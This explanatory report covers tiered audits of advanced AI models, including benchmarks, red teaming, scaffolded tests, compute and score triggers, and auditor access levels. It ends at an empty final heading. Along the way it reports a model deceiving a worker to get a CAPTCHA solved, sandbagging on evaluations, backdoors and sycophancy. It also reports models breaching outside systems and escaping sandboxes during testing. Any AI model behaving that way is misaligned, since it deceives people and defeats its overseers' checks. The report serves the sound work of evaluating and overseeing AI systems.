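# Tiered audits of advanced AI models: benchmarks, adversarial testing and scaffolded elicitation

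## What a tiered audit is and where the idea comes from

A tiered audit tests an artificial intelligence (AI) model at increasing depth. Auditors start with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that yield a score. They then move to adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave through the same interface as ordinary users. In the deepest tier, auditors give the model tools, train it further or examine its internals to draw out what it can do and what it tends to do. Either the developer or an outsider may run the audit to check a claim about the model. The tiers reflect the idea that a more capable model needs a deeper test.

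Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new language model could break into a company's computer network. At tier 1, the auditor gives the model a few hundred exam questions about computer security, each in a single prompt, and counts the correct answers. A high score shows that the model has an intruder's textbook knowledge, but not that it could carry out an intrusion. At tier 2, security specialists chat with the model and try to get usable attack help from it by rewording refused requests, inventing cover stories, or splitting the job into pieces that look innocent. They learn how well the refusals hold and whether the help is any good. At tier 3, the auditor builds a small network of dummy machines and connects the model to a command line on one of them. The model runs commands and reads the results for hours, and the auditor sees whether it reaches the machine that holds a planted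 secret. The auditor may first train the model not to refuse, to avoid mistaking a refusal for inability.

Different tiers can produce different results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model in 2023, reports that outside security experts found GPT-4 could explain some software vulnerabilities if the source code fit in its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It did poorly at building exploits for the same vulnerabilities. A quiz would have detected the ability to explain them but missed the failure to build exploits. The result is long out of date as a measure of AI's abilities, but the difference between explaining a flaw and exploiting one is a good reason not to stop at quizzes.

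### The basic terms

The word "audit" has no settled meaning. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk that draws on a review of probably hundreds of assessment efforts, Bogen complains that people use "audit", "red teaming" and "evaluation" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for dramatically different activities. In *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reserves "third-party audit" for a deep, independent assessment of risks and treats an evaluation as a broader look at capabilities. The broad sense of "audit" is more useful here, so in this report a model audit is a structured test, by the developer or an outsider, of what a model can do, tends to do or is prevented from doing. A tier is one level of depth in such an audit.

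Capability is what a model can do when it is trying and is well prompted and properly equipped, such as whether it could break into a network. Propensity is what a model tends to do when it has several options. An example is whether a model given an ordinary maintenance job would break into a neighbouring machine because that was quicker.

A single transcript can provide evidence about both capability and propensity. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether the model could get people to do simple jobs for it. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC was testing a capability, but the lie is also evidence about the model's propensity to deceive. That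 evidence is weak, because OpenAI hand-picked the examples in its system card and one exchange doesn't show how often the model would lie.

Propensity tests can also be simple enough to belong in tier 1, alongside knowledge quizzes. For example, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) is a multiple-choice test of whether a model relies on stereotypes. Its score runs from −1 (strong bias against the stereotype) through 0 (no bias) to 1 (strong bias towards it).

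Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use, such as refusal training and classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. Testing a model with its safeguards on serves a different purpose from testing it with them off. OpenAI's experts had versions of GPT-4 for both purposes, an early one with few mitigations and later ones closer to release. Auditors now use the term "helpful-only model" for a version without refusal training, which lets them measure capability directly. To test the safeguards themselves, auditors usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial attempts, under a stated budget, that produce the forbidden result.

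Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full capability or its real propensities. Anthropic calls getting a model to perform near its limits "a fundamentally difficult research endeavor". The prompt may be clumsy, or the model may lack a tool that a real attacker would supply. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and deliberately score lower than it could because of what a high score would lead to, which is called sandbagging. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out and what better methods could draw out. This gap matters most when a developer relies on an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, since weak elicitation can miss a capability the model has.

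A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In the simple scaffold that ARC built for GPT-4, the model wrote code, a program ran it and returned the output, and the model wrote the next piece. The model could also reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then asked whether the combined system, on a rented cloud server with a little money, could earn more, set up more copies of itself and make itself harder to stop.

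*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some inside information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). White-box access is full access. The auditor can inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer) and gradients (which show how small changes would shift its output), and can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples.

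Casper and colleagues place "de facto white-box" access between grey-box and white-box access. It lets an auditor run any procedure on the model but not copy its parameters. They treat fine-tuning as possible from this level up, and they describe the level as a very light grey, so a developer's fine-tuning service, to which an auditor submits examples without touching the weights, fits under grey-box access. They also name a separate kind, "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

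### The typology and its sources

The tiers come from a list in Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*. It has four entries.

- **Single-shot or few-shot benchmarking** measures performance on specific tasks, such as a set of multiple-choice questions. Single-shot means one prompt and one answer, with no tools, feedback or second attempt; a few-shot prompt includes a few worked examples before the question.
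- **Black-box adversarial testing** deliberately exploits the model to produce outputs that nobody intended, such as an offensive image or instructions for a cyberattack. It may call on specialists, for example in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
- **Grey-box, white-box or scaffolding-enhanced adversarial tests** elicit capabilities and propensities, either with extensive tooling on top of the model or through analysis of its internals.
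- **Systemic impact evaluations** look past the model to the people and institutions around it. They include studies of users, safety monitoring across whole systems, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people at a task.

The three tiers leave out systemic impact evaluations, which come last in the list, because these evaluations do not examine the model in more depth.

Stein and colleagues turn the list into tiers with one cautious sentence: "The required comprehensiveness of an audit may scale with an AI model's capabilities." They add that highly capable models, such as those trained with a great deal of computing power, may need more rigorous audits. They offer no experiment or worked argument for this, since their paper is about who should audit, a question they approach by comparing nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, from aircraft certification to company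 accounts. The typology takes up less than a page. When they assign auditors to tests, they put black-box and deeper adversarial testing in a single row, so even their own paper makes little use of the distinction between tier 2 and tier 3.

They cite a handful of developers' documents for the tiers, and these record practice rather than a theory of depth. The GPT-4 system card describes tests from every tier. OpenAI ran automated tests of how readily the model produced hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice. From August 2022 it also recruited more than fifty outside experts to probe the model by hand. ARC ran its scaffolded test. Another tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the literature, molecules and the web, planning chemical synthesis, and checking whether a compound is on sale. The tester then had it look for compounds to buy that were similar to a leukaemia drug.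 It found some, and OpenAI notes that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous substances.

All these tests covered one model family, but the card does not present them as steps in which one result requires the testers to move to the next. OpenAI describes its red teaming as a cycle of guessing where the risk is highest, testing there, adjusting, and repeating as new mitigations arrive.

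An ordering does appear in Anthropic's post of October 2023. It goes through six kinds of evaluation from less to more challenging:

1. multiple-choice tests;
2. evaluation suites built by third parties;
3. ratings by crowdworkers;
4. red teaming by national-security specialists;
5. evaluations that a model writes;
6. an audit by an outside organisation.

Anthropic's ranking clearly resembles the tiers, and Stein and colleagues describe one benchmark in nearly the same words as Anthropic's post: Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which scores accuracy on 57 tasks from mathematics to law. But Anthropic ranked the methods by how difficult they are to use, and the ranking does not reserve the later methods for stronger models. The difficulty is also more than a matter of labour. Models can write an evaluation in minutes, where people need days or months, but the result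 is hard to check and trust.

Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024), which Stein and colleagues also cite, comes closer to tying scrutiny to capability. It reports benchmark scores alongside assessments of catastrophic risk. The think tank IAPS notes in *Responsible Scaling Comparing Government Guidance and Company Policy* that the card tests autonomous replication, biology and cyber capabilities separately, each with its own threshold. Anthropic had committed to such assessments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which set a series of capability thresholds with stricter requirements at each, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Stein and colleagues do not cite the policy, though it is the closest match to their "may scale" sentence. The policy has changed considerably since then, and much of version 3.4, *Responsible Scaling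 Policy* (2026), covers periodic risk reports and their review by outsiders.

### Three scales in one ladder

In the typology, a test can qualify for tier 3 either because the auditor sees inside the model or because the model has a scaffold. The tiers combine three separate scales: the effort the auditor spends, the access the auditor has, and the equipment the model gets.

One small survey suggests that the staff time needed rises sharply between tier 1 and tier 2 but not after that. In the first half of 2024, Stein and colleagues asked eleven specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how much staff time each kind of test would take one to three years ahead, assuming the stakes turned out to be high. They estimated that automated benchmarks would need one to three people for a week, while expert red teaming would need ten to a hundred people for a month, as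 would tests for autonomous replication and deception. With eleven respondents and a tenfold range, these numbers are too rough to rely on. Benchmarks can also take a lot of work. BBQ took its eight developers about two person-years to build. One of Anthropic's best engineers then needed an uninterrupted week to implement it, and it was months before the company was convinced that it measured bias well.

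The auditor's access and the model's equipment can also vary separately. The same estimates list replication and deception tests as needing white-box access, yet ARC ran its replication test on GPT-4 without being able to fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues report that, as far as is publicly known, outside audits of proprietary models up to January 2024 were black-box, with at most limited documentation. A heavily scaffolded test can be fully black-box, and an auditor can spend weeks studying the activations of a model that has no tools. Auditors can also run an ordinary benchmark on a model that has web search and a code interpreter.

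| Test | Auditor's effort | Access | Equipment given to the model | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice knowledge test | Low | Black-box | None | 1 |
| The same test with web search and a code interpreter | Low | Black-box | Tools | 1 by its format, 3 by its equipment |
| Expert red teaming in a chat window | High | Black-box | None | 2 |
| ARC's replication test of GPT-4 | High | Black-box | Code execution, copies of itself | 3 |
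| Automated search for attack prompts, using gradients | Moderate, mostly computing time | White-box | None | 3 |

(The effort column is a rough judgement; the same test can cost far more the first time somebody builds it.)

A higher position on one scale can sometimes reduce what is needed on another. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are more efficient than black-box ones, so an auditor with access to gradients may find in an afternoon of computing what would take specialists at a chat window much longer. But plenty of equipment does not make up for limited access. ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, but OpenAI added that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. Readers would not learn of that reservation from the label "tier 3", but they could see it if the auditor reported the audit's position on all three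 scales.

Bogen sorts assessments on two other scales, independence (who carries them out) and scope (from open-ended exploration to a check of one precise fact). Benchmarks are at the narrow end of the scope scale, and early, free-form red teaming is at the wide end. An auditor who moves from tier 1 to tier 2 may therefore search more widely as well as more deeply, and may find a problem that no one had thought to write a question about.

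## Deciding how deep an audit must go

According to estimates Stein and colleagues collected, expert red teaming can occupy a large team for a month. A developer that releases a new model version every few weeks cannot do this for each one, so someone must decide which versions get deeper tests. A trigger is a score, an amount of training compute, a period of time or an event that requires the auditor to move to a deeper tier. Setting triggers in advance avoids leaving the decision to the weeks before a release, when everyone involved hopes the model has no problems.

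METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, surveyed developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies commonly address when and how often to test, but they differ on what should trigger the tests.

### What can trigger a deeper test

Early on, OpenAI and Anthropic both used training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, to decide when to test. OpenAI's first safety framework had the company evaluate its models at every doubling, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, while Anthropic committed to check at every fourfold increase. Over a sixteenfold increase, OpenAI would test four times and Anthropic twice. Compute is attractive because the developer knows it before training starts, and careless prompting cannot lower it as it can a test score.

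However, capability can rise while compute hardly changes. OpenAI acknowledged this when it revised its policy, writing that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities without as much training as before. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes no compute multiple in its list of deployments that need testing. Some rules instead use effective compute, which adjusts the raw figure for better algorithms, so a run that gets twice as much out of each calculation counts double. But someone has to estimate the efficiency gain, so effective compute lacks the certainty that made raw compute attractive.

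Laws still use compute thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European Union rules, depends on those thresholds, while its separate Preparedness Framework does not. It seems reasonable to use compute as an easy way to decide which models the rules cover, and to use better measures to decide how deeply to test them.

OpenAI's chief scientist has since proposed another yardstick in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, or equivalently by cross-entropy loss, and use it to inform shared safety standards. The loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −log p over all the tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that average.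 With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI put GPT-3.5's loss on its main evaluation set at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91, and reported that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.7 and 0.68, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. An auditor who used a loss threshold would therefore know when to look harder without knowing which abilities to look for, which is a good reason to make the triggered test open-ended.

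The loss also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not any later training. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph despite being almost three years apart, because most of the progress came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. An auditor who relied on the loss alone would have had little reason to test GPT-5.2 more deeply than GPT-4. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because each company splits text into tokens in its own way. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief has also raised the problem of comparison.

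A benchmark score avoids the pretraining problem because it measures the finished model, and it is easy enough to collect for every version. But it only covers abilities that somebody thought to write questions about, and it depends on how well the testers drew those abilities out. OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that passing them does not necessarily mean a model has reached the threshold. If testers make a serious effort and the model still fails an easy task that the dangerous job requires, that is strong evidence that it cannot do the job. A pass is only a reason to test further, which is enough for a benchmark used to trigger a deeper audit.

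Time matters because a model can become more dangerous after release without any change to its weights, for example when someone writes a better scaffold or finds a more effective prompt. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. EU rules also require OpenAI to reconsider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. This doesn't necessarily mean rerunning the tests. Anthropic also produces risk reports on a regular schedule.

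Auditing models every six months is a crude rule. It requires audits of old models that nobody uses, and six months is far too long to wait in a year of fast progress. Its advantage is that it triggers an audit even when everybody believes that nothing has changed.

A new tool or a new form of deployment can make the same weights more dangerous. OpenAI's policy requires retesting a model that has already passed if the company lets customers fine-tune it, releases its weights or adds significant features, and the change means the old reports no longer reasonably apply. Releasing the weights is the clearest case, since an attacker can then train the refusals away, and OpenAI's testers are supposed to fine-tune the model themselves when they expect such a release. The word "significant" is a weakness in the policy, because a company might connect a model to a calendar, some months later to a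 mailbox and later still to a payment service, without any single step looking large enough to reopen the audit.

An incident is the most convincing trigger for a deeper audit, and also the worst one, because the harm comes first. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed the workloads individually to decide which could resume.

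OpenAI also widened its monitoring after the breach. It had previously concentrated on the workloads it considered riskiest, which were internal deployments of frontier models and frontier reinforcement-learning runs. It now monitors every reinforcement-learning run and every evaluation with tools for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. An incident at one company can also prompt others to review their records. Free Press Journal reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that Claude models, too, appeared to have broken into outside systems during testing.

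### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

The Preparedness Framework combines several of these triggers in one procedure. It sets two thresholds each, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at either threshold, and also during development for a Critical model.

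The first step is to decide whether a model needs testing. It does if the new or updated deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold and no existing safeguards report addresses the resulting risk. This covers every frontier model meant for outside customers and any agent for internal use that substantially extends what AI can do. A smaller or fine-tuned copy of a model that fell below High usually needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think its capabilities have jumped. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, decides unclear cases.

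Each covered model then goes through "scalable evaluations". These are automated tests of proxies for the dangerous capability, each with an "indicative threshold" that OpenAI has set beforehand. Staff compile the results in a report, and the Safety Advisory Group has three options:

- find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, and recommend safeguards;
- find that it has not, and recommend no further action;
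- ask for a "deep dive", which can include expert red teaming, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

OpenAI's indicative thresholds are not quite a trigger for deeper testing, because no score obliges anyone to run a deep dive. OpenAI explicitly describes a finding of "no further action" only for models that score below those thresholds. After a higher score, the group may ask for more evidence, or it may accept that the model has crossed the capability threshold and go straight to safeguards. Skipping the deep dive is cautious enough if the group goes straight to safeguards. The gap is that a low score allows the group to stop without a deep dive.

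OpenAI also describes deep dives as periodic checks on whether the automated tests work, which is a separate purpose from getting a second opinion on a suspicious model. If it ran deep dives only after high scores, it would learn how often the tests raise false alarms but not how often they miss a dangerous model. To learn about misses, it has to run some deep dives on models that scored low, but the framework sets no schedule for these.

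OpenAI's two levels, scalable evaluations and deep dives, do not line up with the three tiers. For its capability evaluations in general, OpenAI wants the most capable settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best scaffolds available. An automated hacking test with that equipment belongs to tier 3, but it falls in OpenAI's lower level because OpenAI divides the levels by human effort, and "scalable" mostly means that no expert has to be present. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the scalable evaluations cheap and the deep dives rigorous and less frequent. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company made the split because it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and the tests have to keep up.

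OpenAI first applied version 2 to its models o3 and o4-mini, and the Safety Advisory Group found that neither reached High in any category. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a much later model, on the basis of internal evaluations over a few days and expert assessments. It immediately extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. After more evaluations, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. It now believed that Astra, if suitably equipped, could discover new vulnerabilities in many hardened systems and write working exploits for them without human direction.

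That order is worth copying. OpenAI tightened its controls after the quick tests and left the decision to confirm or lift the classification until after the slower ones. If it had waited for confirmation, people would have used the model for more than three weeks under controls meant for a weaker one.

Version 2 still appears to be in force, though probably not for long. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it would change the framework to unify its safeguards across training and deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges the company's measures by stage, from research through internal to external deployment, and the next version may be organized the same way.

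The Frontier Governance Framework has not replaced the Preparedness Framework either, which OpenAI still calls "the foundation" of its approach. But it sets a much lower bar for harm, covering the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A model could pose that risk and still fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's definition, so an auditor needs to know which harm a trigger is meant to catch before judging whether the trigger is low enough. For harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, OpenAI thinks monitoring after deployment often works better than any test before it, so a deeper audit tier may not be the right response.

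### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

A company whose models trail the leaders has a different problem, since most of what it trains is unlikely to be dangerous. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for such companies, with blanks for them to fill in. A developer who adopts it starts with low-cost benchmarks, and may treat the model as safe from catastrophic risk as long as three conditions hold:

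1. The model scores below a general capability threshold, which METR suggests setting below the state of the art of early 2024.
2. It scores below "pre-hazard" thresholds on benchmarks related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
3. Nobody has specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any condition fails, a fuller set of tests and safeguards takes effect immediately.

METR leaves the threshold scores blank but gives reference points. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts score 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73.1% and the older GPT-4o scored 57.4%. METR wants the threshold significantly below all of these, so a developer might set it at 45%. A model that reaches the threshold on any benchmark goes on to a deeper audit.

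A benchmark score triggers the fuller regime, in which the developer looks for tasks that the dangerous capability would require and that the model robustly cannot do. To establish this, testers have to match the effort that a malicious actor with the weights might make, using fine-tuning, good scaffolding and whatever other tools help most. They repeat the process for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one they evaluated, and at least every six months.

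METR also has the developer forecast how much more training compute would take its models over the thresholds. This may be the most useful part of the template, because deep tests take time to arrange and a company that expects to cross a threshold can hire testers beforehand.

The template also sometimes lets a developer argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing the model's general abilities with those of another model that has already been through published tests. This saves a lot of work, but the developer also inherits whatever the other model's testers missed.

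By late 2026 the early-2024 mark is low, and many companies well behind the leaders will exceed it. Raising it as the frontier advances would be a mistake, at least for the pre-hazard thresholds, because a model that helps a novice make a pathogen is dangerous whether or not a rival's model is better at it. METR itself cautions that the fuller regime in the template may not be adequate for the most advanced developers.

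### What a lower trigger costs

An invented example shows why the choice of threshold matters. A developer produces 40 model versions in a year, and 4 of them are dangerous, but nobody knows which. Every version goes through an automated screen, and any that scores above the threshold gets a deep test. We assume for now that the deep test is always right.

With a high trigger, the screen misses 25% of the dangerous versions and flags 20% of the harmless ones, so it sends 3 of the 4 dangerous versions and about 7.2 of the 36 harmless ones to deep testing. With a low trigger, it misses only 5% of the dangerous versions but flags half of the harmless ones, so it sends 3.8 dangerous versions and 18 harmless ones. Suppose a deep test costs $200,000.

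| Rule | Deep tests | Dangerous versions missed, on average | Cost of deep tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High trigger | 10.2 | 1 | $2.04 million |
| Low trigger | 21.8 | 0.2 | $4.36 million |
| Deep test for every version | 40 | 0 | $8 million |

The low trigger requires 11.6 more deep tests than the high one and catches 0.8 more dangerous versions. That is 14.5 deep tests, or $2.9 million, for each extra dangerous version caught. The low trigger is worth the extra money if a missed version is expected to do more than $2.9 million of damage.

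For harms of the size OpenAI has in mind, this decision is easy. If a missed version had only a one in ten thousand chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected damage would still be $10 million. Deep tests for all 40 versions are harder to justify, because compared with the low trigger they cost another $18.2 million per dangerous version caught, which is more than the $10 million in expected damage.

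Staff time may limit deep tests more than money does. If a deep test takes four weeks and the company has one team that can run it, the team can do 13 a year. That is enough for the high trigger but not for the low one, which would force the company to build a second team or hold versions back. Deep tests also carry a risk, since models from several leading developers have got past safeguards and sandboxes during testing.

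The averages also make the high trigger look better than it is. If the screen's mistakes are independent, the chance of missing at least one of the four dangerous versions is about 68% (1 − 0.75⁴) with the high trigger and about 19% with the low one.

Real auditors rarely know their miss rate. OpenAI wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of dangerous models that the screen flags, and precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous. In the example, the low trigger raises recall from 75% to 95% but lowers precision from about 29% to 17%. OpenAI does not say which it would favor when they conflict, or how much of either it needs.

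METR's rule that one high score is enough can improve this trade-off. Suppose the developer uses two benchmarks, each with the high trigger's error rates, and deep-tests any version that either one flags. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 6.25% of the dangerous versions and flags 36% of the harmless ones. That means about 16.7 deep tests and 0.25 misses, which is nearly as safe as the low trigger with five fewer deep tests. But the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If testers prompt the model badly or leave out a tool it needs, its score will probably drop on both benchmarks, and the second benchmark will add much less.

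### When the trigger is the weakest test

That last problem leads to the main objection to score-based triggers, which is that they make the decision to test deeply depend on the shallowest and least well-elicited measurement in the audit. A model that is dangerous only when it has tools or further training will do poorly on a benchmark, so it will never reach the test that provides them. The misses will therefore be concentrated among the models for which tier 3 exists, rather than falling at random as in the example. A model that deliberately underperforms on the benchmark avoids the deeper test in the same way.

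One response is to leave a safety margin. If a score of 60 would indicate danger and better elicitation might add 15 points, the trigger should be 45 or lower. METR asks for conservative thresholds largely for this reason. OpenAI applies a margin later, when it classifies a model. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.

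Margins work well when evaluators can estimate the size of the shortfall, but they do little about an ability that is absent without the right tool and complete with it. Sandbagging is also hard to cover with a fixed number of points. OpenAI plans to find elicitation methods that overcome it, or to use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. A developer who keeps lowering the trigger to be safe will eventually flag every model, and the money spent on the screen will be wasted.

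Where the budget allows, it is better to make the screen less shallow. OpenAI's instructions to test without refusals and with the best scaffolds do this, and they can apply to automated tests as well as expert ones. Each run then costs more than a question-and-answer test. The screen still measures proxies, but models that need tools to be dangerous are tested with those tools.

Another response is to run some deep tests regardless of the score. In the example, the high trigger lets about 30 versions through, one of them dangerous. If the developer picks 6 of the 30 at random for a deep test, it has a 20% chance of finding the dangerous one. That comes to 30 deep tests per dangerous version caught, about twice as many as lowering the trigger would take. Random testing is therefore an inefficient way to catch dangerous versions, and is more useful for measuring how often the screen misses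 them. Even that requires many tests, since the developer would have to test 29 of the 30 versions to be 95% sure of finding the single dangerous one. A developer would need to pool several years of results, or share them with other developers, before it could estimate its miss rate with much confidence.

For a developer's most capable models, the best course is to run all the tiers in parallel, without waiting for a score. A screen saves very little when about half the models are likely to be dangerous. Suppose that 5 of 10 are. The high trigger would send 4.75 models on to deep tests and miss 1.25 dangerous ones. Deep tests for all ten would catch those 1.25 with 5.25 more tests, or 4.2 for each additional dangerous model caught. In the 40-version example, the same change took about 30 tests for each one caught.

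"Most capable" is itself a trigger that requires measurement, and a single measure could misjudge a model, as the case of GPT-5.2 shows. But the auditor only needs a rough ranking, and can count a model as frontier if it comes near the top on any of several measures, such as compute, loss and benchmark scores.

Auditors can then use the screen for the easier job of sorting updates and smaller copies of a fully audited model. They already know how much capability skilled testers could draw out of the parent model. A descendant that outscores its parent on any dangerous-capability test should go straight to a deep test, even if it scores far below the official threshold.

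## Arranging access, time, independence and containment

A deep test achieves little if the auditor has only a chat window and four days. The developer and the auditor usually agree on access and time in a contract before testing starts, and these terms limit which tests are possible. For example, an auditor who cannot fine-tune the model cannot check how easily further training would undo its refusals.

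Audits used to be simpler to arrange. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would. An auditor needs little more than an account to do that. A test in which the model runs commands for hours also requires machines to run them on, live monitoring and someone with the authority to stop the test.

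### What black-box access misses

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because a model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try. The auditor has to guess which inputs matter, and will miss failures that only other inputs trigger. The extreme case is a backdoor, where someone has trained the model to behave normally unless the input contains a particular phrase. An auditor who doesn't know the phrase will almost certainly never test it.

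Black-box auditors also cannot test the parts of a system separately. When a request fails, the model may have refused it, or a filter may have blocked it before the model saw it. The difference matters because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter.

A developer who knows what the auditor will ask can also train the model to answer those questions well without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers does not solve this, because language models' explanations often do not match the reasoning that produced the answer.

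Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of internal access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose an auditor worries that a model changes its answers when a user mentions being conservative or liberal. A black-box auditor could compare a thousand pairs of answers and find no difference, but the next pair might still show one. An auditor with access to the activations can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably hasn't kept the information it would need to pander. If it succeeds, the result is less informative, since a model may represent a user's politics and still answer everyone alike.

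Access to the developer's code and documents also helps auditors. Developers can spend weeks or months finding the right settings for fine-tuning, and an auditor who has to rediscover them will probably do it worse. The developer's own test results let the auditor concentrate on what the developer did not test.

The argument for white-box access is stronger on what black-box tests miss than on how much white-box tests find. Casper and colleagues concede that some of the most effective attacks on language models are prompts written by hand, and that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect. Three of them also worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models for safety risks and would benefit from better access. But an auditor with white-box access can still run every black-box test, so the extra access cannot make the audit less informative. The dispute is mainly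 about the cost of that access and the risk of leaks.

### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels that a contract could refer to, each adding to the one before. They had in mind the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice.

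| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box access before release, with checkpoints (versions saved during training), a helpful-only version, the model's written reasoning, and the option to switch classifiers off | System prompt, available tools, outline of training topics, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
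| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, control over sampling, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Tool configurations, run-time settings, detailed description of internal test methods | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full access to activations, gradients and classifiers; fine-tuning with a custom loss function | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, scaffold design, filter thresholds | A step change in capability, a release decision that depends on the result, or cases where privacy-preserving tools can support white-box access |

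AL1's black-box access is much better than a customer's because it includes a helpful-only version of the model and the model's written reasoning, which help an auditor tell a refusal from a lack of ability.

The log-probabilities in AL2 are most useful for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular forbidden answer in 1 of every 1,000 attempts. An auditor who samples 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An auditor who can get log-probabilities for text they supply can enter the forbidden answer, add up the values for its tokens and calculate its probability in a single pass. This only works for wording the auditor can specify in advance, and a model can usually phrase the same answer in many ways.

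Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any remaining risks. Companies have also provided its main parts before, but separately. OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune models and see log-probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers several versions of their safeguards and explained how these work. As of January 2026, however, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried AL3's white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence for its benefits came from open models.

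The advice on when to use each level is vague. Charnock and colleagues do not explain how to tell a significant jump from a step change, and in one passage they recommend AL3 for "significant jumps" too. A developer also has an incentive to call an update minor. Tying each level to a trigger set in advance, such as a benchmark score, would be better.

### The security objection and its safeguards

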